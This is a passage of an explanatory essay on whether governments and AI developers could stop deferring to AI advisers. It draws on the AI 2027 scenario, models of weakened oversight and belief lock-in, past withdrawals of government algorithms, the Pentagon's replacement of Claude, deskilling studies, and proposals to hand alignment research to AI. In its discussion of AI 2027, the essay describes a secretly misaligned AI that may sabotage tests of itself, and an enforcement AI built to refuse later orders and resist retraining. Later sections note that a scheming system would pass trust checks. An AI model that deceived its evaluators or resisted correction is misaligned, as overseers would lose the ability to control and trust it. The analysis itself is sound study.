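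The committee keeps all of these powers, and Safer-4 really does obey it. Even so, the AIs in effect steer a summit with China in June 2028. Some American delegates wear earpieces that give them Safer-4's advice, and the Chinese delegates consult their own model, DeepCent-2. A month later, the two AIs negotiate a treaty between themselves. Kokotajlo has explained that the committee raises no objection because, whenever its members objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently told them why they were wrong and they eventually agreed, so objecting had only wasted time.

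Approval by such a committee says very little about whether a recommendation is good. Suppose that 90 percent of Safer-4's recommendations are good and that, after hearing its arguments, the committee accepts 98 percent of the good ones and 95 percent of the bad ones. The probability that an accepted recommendation is good is

(0.90 × 0.98) / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.903.

The committee's review has raised it from 90 percent to 90.3 percent. If a member proposed to stop relying on Safer-4, the committee would hear Safer-4's arguments about that too, and a decision to continue would be about as uninformative as its review was.

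China's leaders are in a worse position, because DeepCent-2 is secretly misaligned. American diplomats offer tests that could expose it, and the Chinese have older models build and run them. The results are reassuring, but the Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has effectively been in charge of security at China's data centers. An AI adviser that controls security can influence the evidence about itself as well as the arguments leaders hear.

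*AI 2027* is fiction, and its writers consider this ending optimistic about alignment. It also doesn't show that the committee would be unable to stop relying on the AIs' advice, since Safer-4 would presumably obey an order to stop advising. The writers think the committee would eventually have to either surrender its power to democratic institutions or use the AIs to subvert them, and that subverting them would probably let it lock in its power indefinitely. The people on the committee would therefore still decide who rules, however much advice they took.

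An honest AI adviser could even make it easier for people to stop relying on it. Safer-4 accurately describes its secret talks with DeepCent-2 to the White House, and a system that honest would presumably give the best case for its own removal if asked. People who cannot check whether their AI adviser is honest could decide in advance to stop relying on it on a set date unless they vote to continue after hearing other advisers. The AI might still have shaped their beliefs by then, but continuing would at least require a decision.

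A private AI adviser can also weaken oversight without persuading anybody. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, use a mathematical model of a chief executive and a company board to show how. They cite a large international survey in which AI use by top executives rose by more than half in 2025. Their argument has four steps:

1. The chief executive finds a possible deal and learns whether she can assess it alone.
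2. If she can't, she can ask the board, which is usually able to help. But asking suggests that she is less capable than the board thought, so the board may replace her.
3. She asks only if the help is worth the risk to her job, so shareholders who want her to ask must choose a fairly friendly board.
4. With a private AI adviser, she has another source of help that carries no such risk, so the board must be friendlier still.

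Let π be the probability that the board replaces a chief executive who has revealed that she needs help. Let *w* be her bonus for a successful deal, *B* the value she places on keeping her job, and η the probability that helping her distracts the board from other duties and wipes out the gain. Without AI, she asks for help only if

π ≤ (1 − η)*w* / *B*.

If the AI can solve a problem that she cannot with probability κ, the condition becomes

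π ≤ (1 − η − κ)*w* / *B*.

In Ferreira and Li's example, with η = 0.4 and κ = 0.2, the best π for shareholders falls from 0.50 to about 0.28. This is partly because shareholders can pay a smaller bonus to a chief executive whose job is safer, and a smaller bonus gives her less reason to ask for help. The company loses value because it keeps weak chief executives longer. If AI instead improves the chief executive's own skills, the company gains value, but the board still monitors her less. Giving the board AI as well offsets part of this effect, but reversing it would require AI to improve directors' skills much more than the chief executive's.

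A head of government with a private AI adviser has a similar reason not to bring a half-formed plan to the cabinet, and ministers would then learn less about both the plan and the leader. The comparison is loose, because shareholders in the model deliberately weaken the board to encourage the chief executive to be candid, and voters cannot control a cabinet as precisely. The model gives a reason to expect weaker oversight of leaders who use AI, but it does not show that the change would be permanent. It covers only two periods, and shareholders could appoint a stricter board again if they accepted that the chief executive would stop asking it for help.

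### When people and an AI learn from each other

People who might withdraw from an AI's advice first have to notice that something is wrong with it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how everyone who uses an AI might become confident in the same mistake. They use "lock-in" for a state in which some set of beliefs or values has become dominant and persistent. Their model works as follows:

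1. A group of *N* agents, made up of one AI and *N* − 1 people, tries to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how many years a treaty will last.
2. In every round, each person makes a new measurement, which is noisy but right on average.
3. Each person combines all their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, to which they give a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means that they trust it as much as their own evidence, and a weight of 0.1 means that they discount it tenfold.
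4. The AI combines everybody's estimates, giving each a weight of λ₁, and announces the result.
5. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

Confidence in this model means precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate. People's own measurements add to it at a steady rate. Confidence that passes from the people to the AI and back again grows or shrinks on each round trip by a factor of

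(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this factor is below 1, the borrowed confidence fades and the group's estimates approach the truth. If it is above 1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs any new measurement. Any errors in the early estimates then persist, no matter how much evidence people collect.

With 101 agents, weights of 0.09 give a factor of 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, and the group finds the truth, while weights of 0.11 give a factor of 1.21, and the group settles on a false value. Over ten round trips, one unit of confidence shrinks to 0.12 at the lower weights and grows to 6.7 at the higher ones. When Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with a factor of 0.9, the estimates converged on the truth. With a factor of 1.1, all 15 settled on a wrong answer.

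This threshold is low because the AI adds up the confidence of everyone it hears from, so people and the AI can discount each other almost tenfold and still go wrong. If the AI averaged their estimates instead, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the factor would equal λ₂. The group would then go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence, regardless of the group's size. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

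The result also depends on people never talking to each other and never accounting for what the AI has learned from them. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions could move a group's beliefs back toward the truth. An AI can get independent evidence more easily about code than about treaties, so the model may fit strategy better than programming.

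Qiu and colleagues also tried the idea with language models. They had 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play people with opinions on questions from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that took its views from the group. On all four questions, opinions bunched near one extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The instructions probably caused some of this, because the researchers described the authority as an expert, set how much each simulated person trusted it, and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance. Nobody in the simulation received new evidence that could have corrected a mistake.

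Evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. They could test three dates on which the site switched to a new version of a model, and on their main measure the trend turned downward at each one. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the most active 1 percent of users, new model versions were associated with less variety in all six variants of the analysis, but only two results were statistically significant.

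Qiu and colleagues are not certain why variety dropped after the updates, and they call their evidence preliminary. People can also write about fewer ideas without believing anything false, so the chat logs are only indirect evidence about the model's main prediction.

The mathematics in the paper's appendix suggests that this kind of lock-in would not survive a loss of trust. Qiu and colleagues extend their proof to trust that changes over time, but only if the factor always stays above 1 by some margin. They don't cover a group that starts above the threshold and later drops below it, though their equations imply that it would recover. If the weights stay at 0.11 for 50 round trips, one unit of early confidence grows almost 14,000-fold. If the weights then fall to 0.09, about 45 more round trips shrink it back to its original size. Meanwhile, people would keep accumulating their own measurements,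 which were right on average throughout.

In this model, a false belief lasts only as long as people trust the AI. That could still be a long time, because people who agree with the AI and with one another see little reason to trust it less.

### From long dependence to permanence

Dependence, competition, persuasion and shared error can all prolong deference, but each can also end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people permanently lose the means to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, so dependence and temporary delegation do not count. The paper therefore distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to keep or recover it. A country could have little influence over its AI systems today and still be very likely to regain it.

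In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

Such an institution would first need to remember its values. Written constitutions leave later readers to argue about what the founders meant, but an institution with AGI could preserve whole AI minds and ask them to judge new situations. Error-correcting codes would keep the stored minds accurate, and keeping copies in many places would protect them from local disasters.

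The institution's AI systems would also have to keep acting on those values. Finnveden and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, and that even an aligned system might change as it learns. The institution could guard against such changes by starting a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, or by having many copies with slightly different experiences vote. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted on some question, a majority would be wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. Voting would not help if all the copies drifted in the same direction. A very cautious institution could also forbid the kinds of reasoning that might change its values, or even stop technological progress.

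Finally, an institution could last because nobody else is strong enough to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution of similar strength. They expect it could survive most natural disasters, and that only aliens or eventually running out of resources would probably end it.

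They claim only that this is feasible. It may be that almost nobody would want to found an institution whose goals even its founders could never change. But if the requirements they list are roughly right, ordinary deference falls well short of meeting them, as the treaty case shows.

| What permanence requires | A ministry that takes an AI's advice on treaties | The enforcement treaty |
|---|---|---|
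| Goals that do not drift | The developer replaces the model every year or so, and its judgment changes | Both countries build the terms into the AI systems of their armies and police |
| Nobody able to change those goals | Ministers can dismiss the system, and its developer can retrain it | The AI systems must refuse later orders and resist retraining |
| No outside power able to end the arrangement | Voters, courts or a foreign power could end it | The two countries must stay stronger than everyone else |

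Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. A government that defers to a corrigible AI is in roughly this position, because anyone with the authority to end the deference could still do so, however long it had lasted. To make the deference permanent, someone would have to remove that authority or make it useless.

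Cotton-Barratt and Douglas reach a similar conclusion from a longer view of history. They argue that nobody has ever really chosen the world's long-term direction, which has mostly resulted from forces such as evolution, markets and arms races. This could change if a person, group or AI system with enough power could foresee and shape new forces, cared about the distant future, and could coordinate well enough to act on its plans. They call this change the Choice Transition and think it would probably never be reversed, because whoever was in control could prevent any new force from taking over. They also think values can hardly become locked in without it.

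AI advice could supply much of the foresight and some of the coordination. It would not by itself make a government care about the next thousand years, or give it enough power to shape them. Thousands of ministries could defer to AI on every important question and still compete with one another, with nobody controlling the overall result.

A reader of *The Choice Transition* objected that permanent steering would be harder than it sounds, because it would mean controlling all competition forever. Even learning may involve trying many things and keeping what works, which would allow unplanned forces to return. If this is right, competition makes each government reluctant to stop deferring, but it also keeps the future unsettled, since a rival can always displace the leader. The kind of lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues describe requires competition to end, either through one side's victory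 or through an agreement that nobody can leave.

Deference could still help bring about such an ending. If people had let misaligned AI systems get into a position to take over, the systems could remove people's authority to stop them. Leaders could also give up that authority voluntarily, on an AI's advice. In *AI 2027*, the treaty between the United States and China depends on a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which must enforce the terms despite any later order or attempt to retrain it. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-compliant AIs. The AIs design this arrangement, but it takes effect because the leaders who rely on their advice agree to it.

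## Whether deference can be withdrawn afterwards

Leaders could probably stop deferring to an AI unless they had given up their authority by treaty, as they do in *AI 2027*. An AI adviser holds no office, so it cannot sign a law, command an army or dismiss a minister, and officials can stop consulting it whenever they like. If a government distrusts one model, it can switch to a rival company's. An AI adviser may be easier to remove than a human one, since it has no allies in parliament and will not publicly criticise the government after it is dismissed. Governments have dropped automated systems before, including some that ministers had defended for years.

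This argument is right about legal power. But withdrawal also means that people who are able to make the decision start making it again, which has four requirements:

- someone notices a reason to withdraw;
- someone who accepts that reason has the authority to act on it;
- there are people able to take over the work;
- the institution can bear the cost, including slower or worse decisions while people relearn the work.

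All four are necessary. A parliament with full control over treaties and a large staff of capable diplomats will still keep its AI adviser if it never sees any sign that the advice is bad.

### Withdrawal after visible errors

Three well-known reversals involved systems much simpler than a modern AI adviser.

| System | What it did | When the government dropped it | What exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
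| England's exam algorithm | Set grades for pupils who could not sit exams | Four days after publishing the A-level results | Pupils compared their grades with their teachers' predictions |
| Australia's Robodebt | Calculated welfare debts from annual income | About three years after its full launch | Complaints, press reports, tribunal rulings and finally a court case |
| The Netherlands' SyRI | Flagged people for possible benefit or tax fraud | More than five years after it gained a legal basis | A lawsuit over its secrecy |

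England canceled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm that set the spread of grades at each school, based largely on the school's past results, and assigned them to pupils by rank. On August 13, about 39 percent of A-level grades, which decide university places, came out lower than the teachers had predicted. Pupils protested, and on August 17 the government gave them the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

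All four requirements were unusually easy to meet. Every pupil could see the difference between the two grades, ministers had clear authority, and the teachers had already done the work. The downside was that the share of A-levels with one of the top two grades rose from about 25 percent in 2019 to about 38 percent, and universities had to find room for more students than they had planned for.

Robodebt took much longer to end, although its mistake was simple. Welfare payments depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the system divided annual income from tax records by 26. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the system would spread the A$26,000 over the whole year. It would calculate that the person had been earning A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and demand money back.

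People who received these demands could often see what was wrong, and newspapers were reporting the problem by early 2017. That year, members of an appeals tribunal began to rule that averaging could not prove a debt. The department kept using averaging and did not appeal the rulings, which would have put the question before a higher court. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had doubted the method's legality as early as 2014.

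The victims noticed the error years before anyone with authority acted on it. The government was counting on the savings, and few people on benefits could afford to go to court. Governments could keep relying on AI advice despite known mistakes for similar reasons, especially if a minister had risked their career on the system that gave it.

SyRI is an unusual case because nobody had to prove it had made a mistake. It combined data from many agencies to flag people for possible fraud investigations. Privacy groups and a trade union federation sued, and the state would not disclose how the system calculated risk. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

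A similar rule for AI advisers would let a court end deference on the ground that nobody can check the advice, without waiting for a disaster. But the Dutch ruling protected people whose personal data the state was using. A treaty seldom gives an individual citizen such a claim, and courts tend to leave foreign policy to governments.

### Why strategic advice seldom produces visible errors

Unlike a pupil who expected an A and received a C, a head of government who signs the wrong AI treaty has nothing to compare the result with, no known date for learning of it, and no thousands of others in the same position.

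The number of decisions alone makes a large difference to whether any mistakes come to light. Suppose a benefits office makes 20,000 decisions a week, a tenth of them are wrong, and one wrong decision in ten comes to light. The office then learns of about 200 mistakes a week. If a leader takes an AI's advice on 24 strategic decisions in a term, and the same two rates apply, the chance that no mistake comes to light is 0.99²⁴, or about 79 percent. The leader would probably finish the term thinking the AI had never been wrong.

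Even a visible failure may not discredit the AI adviser. If the slowdown treaty collapsed, its supporters could blame the rival, the inspectors or bad luck, and they might be right. Officials might also ask the AI adviser what went wrong. After years of relying on it for facts, they would be inclined to accept its explanation.

Errors can also go unnoticed when outcomes are quick and plentiful, if nobody tallies them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI in medical diagnosis, including a model that hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Doctors usually learn within days whether a patient has sepsis, but routine use of the model had not revealed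 how weak it was.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

A government may also drop an AI system for reasons unrelated to the quality of its output. In February 2026 President Trump directed US agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

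Until recently, Claude was the only AI model permitted to run in classified settings. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, warned Hegseth about this dependence, which he called a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders (Fortune, 2026). They had relied on a single supplier without a replacement ready.

The Pentagon's authority to stop using Claude was fairly secure. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that in August a federal judge struck down much of the wider campaign against Anthropic but left the military free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court upheld a blacklisting made under a different law, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026).

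Getting staff to comply was harder. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some Pentagon staff were deliberately replacing Claude slowly because they were still building automated workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. In April the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model despite the blacklist, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that other agencies were eager for new AI tools by June. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and again in July, and the Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government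 responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

Estimates of how hard it would be to replace Claude varied widely. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on classified networks, who said that swapping one model for another was simple. But Palantir's Maven targeting platform contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude, and the company had to rebuild parts of the platform. One contractor's chief executive told reporters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

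The change went faster than that. On September 10, about six and a half months after the order, Michael said that roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026) reports his remarks in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the move as a success. It is also unclear what the 90 percent measures. Even so, the military apparently replaced a model it had called essential in well under a year.

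The department kept relying on AI, moving the work to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that at the end of August the department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini. One official told Vincent that staff were under orders to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The clearest return to human work was that some staff searched large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel after losing Claude.

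Replacing Claude made the Pentagon less dependent on any one company, and would have removed the danger from that model if it had been scheming. But a commander who used to follow Claude's judgment and now follows ChatGPT's is still deferring to AI, and may even defer more for a while. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, worries that staff will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

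The case is also a weak test of whether leaders can stop relying on AI for strategic advice. Kahn describes Claude's role in the Pentagon as closer to that of a chatbot that summarizes information than that of an autonomous agent. The dispute gave leaders a reason to act even if nobody had noticed bad advice, and they could buy equally capable models. If they had stopped using AI altogether, they would have lost an advantage that rival armies kept.

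A smaller incident came closer to that situation in June, when parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the administration restricted its export. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that this could disrupt some of the agency's work, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. A public account of how analysts managed without the model would be better evidence about dependence than the planned move to new suppliers.

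### Whether people can take the work back

The third requirement depends on how quickly people lose skills they stop using and how quickly they regain them. The most detailed measurements come from medicine.

In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers counted only examinations that the doctors did without the AI. In the three months before the centers introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterward, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648.

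A fall of six percentage points in such a short time is alarming, but the study had no control group, and the patients or the workload may have changed. The doctors also still had AI for their other examinations, so the study could not measure whether their skill would return if AI were withdrawn completely. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimeters.

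| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors appear to have improved, but the improvement almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

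This is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after removal ran from 0.76 to 1.12 times the original odds. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had not helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, though the study included only six people.

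In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step of the route and recognizing failed instruments. Pilots who had kept thinking about the flight while the automation was on seemed to retain these skills better.

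In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did. If strategic judgment works the same way, a minister with thirty years in government could be less ready to take over from an AI than a junior colleague who made a similar decision last month.

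Using simulators and performing colonoscopies are very different from working on treaties, and office work is a closer comparison. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to account for clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm removed the software, staff initially found that they could no longer do the work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running. The study covers one firm and reconstructs events largely from interviews, so it gives no rate of decline, but it does document a real withdrawal.

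An institution can also lose a skill through staff turnover, even if no individual forgets it. Suppose a ministry has 100 analysts who have negotiated treaties without AI, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and their replacements always work with AI. After five years 59 of the original analysts remain, and after ten years 35 do. All 35 might still pass a test of personal skill, but the ministry would struggle to run two negotiations at once without AI.

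Retaining people to review the AI's work may not preserve their ability to make the decisions themselves. A reviewer judges a plan partly by remembering what went wrong with similar plans of their own. Choosing between an AI's options gives no practice in thinking up the options, ordering the steps, deciding under pressure and living with the result. Institutions also tend to hand over the hardest and most expensive decisions first, and those are the ones that used to develop people's judgment. Reviewers may go on writing competent-sounding comments long after they stopped being able to produce the plan themselves. If the AI performs well, nothing exposes the loss, and keeping people in practice looks like a waste of money.

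This argument is plausible but too strong as a general rule. Editors can improve novels they could not have written, and people in the debate experiments judged scientific claims somewhat better after hearing two AIs argue. Contact with a superior AI can also improve people's own decisions. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of play rose markedly after AI programs surpassed people.

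Go players who study with AI still make every move of a tournament game themselves, and they learn within hours who has won. A minister who only approves treaties gets neither that practice nor such quick feedback. The AI's accuracy may matter too. In MIT's model of shared knowledge, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but with very accurate AI, the harm from people learning less outweighs the benefit. If that is right, a government may find it hardest to stop deferring to its most accurate AI advisers.

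An institution can recover a lost skill if someone else has kept it. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in 1998 and restored it in 2015 for fear that an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, and the textbooks were still usable. A ministry that had relied on AI to negotiate could likewise hire diplomats from a country that negotiates without it, if any such country still exists. Knowledge of how a particular rival behaved in past talks would be much harder to recover, because it often exists only in the memories of those who were there.

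### Keeping withdrawal possible

Institutions can prepare to withdraw deference while they still have people who remember how to work without AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, including those of democratic governments and armed forces. They apply the minimum to decisive coalitions, the groups whose votes are enough to pass a decision. This matters because people can hold seats and still have little influence. On the five-seat committee, people with three reserved seats could pass a measure without an AI's vote only if all three agreed, whereas with four seats they could pass it even if one dissented.

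Nobody has tested this rule in a real government, and evidence on a looser requirement, that a person must oversee an algorithm, is discouraging. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required, and that the policies can make faulty systems look legitimate. Reserved seats could likewise become a formality if the ministers who hold them always vote as the AI recommends.

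Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires maintaining expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. Boudreaux told RAND that the two are developing "agency audits," which would estimate how each new AI model might affect human decisions. These proposals come from a mathematical model, and neither has a track record. The Pentagon's surprise in 2026 is some evidence that they are needed, since if it had run an exercise a year earlier on what would happen without Claude, it would have learned that it had no replacement.

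A useful test of reversibility would compare how long an institution needs to resume the work with how long it can wait. If a ministry would take nine months to rebuild a treaty team and the next talks begin in three, it cannot withdraw its deference in time, even if it has the formal power to do so. Forecasts of the time needed to resume can be badly wrong, as the estimate of 12 to 18 months for the Pentagon's systems may have been. The test also becomes a formality if the ministry can pass it by listing staff who did the work years ago.

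Practice runs would give a better estimate of whether deference can be withdrawn. For example, once a quarter a team could make a real decision without AI, committing to an answer before seeing the system's recommendation. Research on pilots supports this indirectly, because pilots who had practiced more recently performed better. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. However, the research compared pilots who already differed in how much they practiced, so it doesn't establish that practice caused the better performance, and no comparable study covers strategy.

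Practice also takes a lot of staff time. If a decision takes five times as much staff time without AI, making one in ten that way raises the total by 40 percent. Managers will be tempted to choose easy decisions, announce the date in advance or let staff consult a chatbot on their own phones. Such a run would give staff little practice, and its success could convince leaders that they can stop deferring to AI when they cannot.

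Independent advisers from different developers help with other requirements, because disagreement between them gives officials a reason to look more closely and a second supplier makes it easier to drop the first. The Pentagon now uses several models, although Michael's stated reason was that the lead among AI developers changes every month, or maybe every week. There is modest experimental support for using different models, since AI judges in Carro and colleagues' mixed panels gave up wrong answers more readily than copies of one model did. Having several advisers adds little if they have learned the same mistakes, or if one contractor's platform gives them all the same summary of the facts. It also doesn't keep people in practice, and a ministry with three excellent AI advisers may see even less need for diplomats who can work alone.

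Expiry dates can limit the authority to defer. A parliament could let a ministry follow an AI system's recommendations on export controls for two years, after which the power would lapse unless members voted to renew it. American surveillance law suggests how this might work. In 2001 Congress gave investigators broad access to business records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act and set the power to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed it several times. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records under that section only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed it, and let the expanded power lapse in 2020.

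The expiry dates forced Congress to keep voting, but for years the votes changed little, because most members and the public did not know how agencies were using the power. Renewing an AI adviser's role could become just as routine if the only account of its performance came from the ministry or the system itself. A parliament could reduce this risk by requiring a report from outside reviewers and the result of a recent practice run before each vote. It would also need to leave time to act on a refusal, because members would almost certainly vote to renew if the power lapsed on a Friday and nobody could do the work on Monday.

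Even the enforcement treaty could have an expiry date. Both armies' AI systems might enforce its terms for twenty years and then leave the two governments free to choose again, which would make the treaty much less dangerous as a lock-in threshold. But each government would have twenty years to prepare for the end of the restrictions, and fear of such preparations was much of the reason for choosing this treaty over the slowdown treaty.

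## Deciding when to hand over alignment strategy

Some alignment researchers, such as Clymer, who describes his goal as putting himself out of a job, plan to defer to AI with no set end date. Under these plans, AI systems would take over the work of making later, more capable AI systems safe, and would decide what to study and when to build the next model.

Clymer considers superintelligence the most dangerous kind of AI and thinks it could arrive soon. People could try to make it safe directly, or make a weaker system safe and let that system do the rest. He prefers the second approach because a weaker system is easier to test. He also expects AI to do most of the remaining work in any case. AI systems working ten times as fast as people would do about five years of research in six months. They could also experiment on the systems they were trying to align, which people cannot do now because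 those systems do not exist yet.

Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research think a developer could be justified in deferring to AI systems even when this is unlikely to go well. They argue that as AI systems improve, a developer that insists on human judgment falls further behind its rivals, and that beyond some level of capability nobody can reliably restrain a hostile system. A developer about to lose its lead may also expect the next company to be less careful.

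### Clymer's three strategies

Clymer compares a developer that wants to replace its researchers with a chief executive who needs someone to run an important project.

| Strategy | What the AI does | What the chief executive would do |
|---|---|---|
| One handover | Finishes the whole job of creating a safe superintelligence | Hire an experienced project manager |
| A chain of handovers | Builds a more capable successor and hands the job on to it | Hire a recruiter, who hires the manager or another recruiter |
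| An adviser | Says whether people should trust it with either of these jobs | Ask a credible friend who wants the post |

A chain of handovers requires less of the first system, but a fault can pass from one system to the next. If each handover had a 98 percent chance of preserving safety, ten in a row would have an 82 percent chance and thirty would have 55 percent. Clymer hopes errors need not build up like this, because the AI systems would find and repair whatever each step had damaged. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push. He doesn't know whether alignment behaves this way, but argues that capable AI systems could investigate the question as well as people could.

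Relying on the adviser means asking a system whether to trust that same system, although it looks like the cautious choice because people still make the decision. Even if the adviser were honest and had excellent judgment, people would not know which considerations it should have weighed. Clymer therefore recommends combining the strategies and wants human researchers to understand for themselves what the later work would involve.

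### Capability and trust

Clymer thinks handing over improves safety if the AI systems meet two conditions. The first is capability, meaning they are better than the people they replace at everything that matters for the job. The second is trustworthiness, meaning they are about as safe as they appear, so that they remain safer than human researchers until the job is done. He expects developers to establish capability fairly easily through conversations, trial work and tests on past research. Trustworthiness is harder to establish because a scheming system would also behave well in all of these.

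One way to argue for trusting AI systems with alignment strategy is to have them study, under human supervision, whether the company should hand it over, until more human research would hardly change the answer. For example, a system might imitate the members of the company's safety team, do several years' worth of their work, and conclude that the company should. If the imitation was faithful, the real team would eventually have reached the same conclusion. The staff would have to verify that the imitation was faithful, mostly by checking samples of the system's records.

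Clymer also requires that the AI systems not all tend to go wrong together. A persuasive but flawed philosophical argument could spread through thousands of copies of one model and change how they all behave, whereas a person still involved might notice and object.

Both conditions compare AI with people, who leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention to alarms. This is a sensible standard for a company that will continue the project either way. But if continued human oversight carried a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and a handover carried 35 percent, Clymer's test would favor the handover. He deliberately leaves aside the absolute risk, which a government that could stop the whole project would need to know.

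### The Basin of Good Deference

Redwood Research's version of the chain relies on what Greenblatt and Stastny call the "Basin of Good Deference." AI systems are in the basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure their successors are more so. The first systems don't have to be perfect, because each generation corrects some of the faults of the one before.

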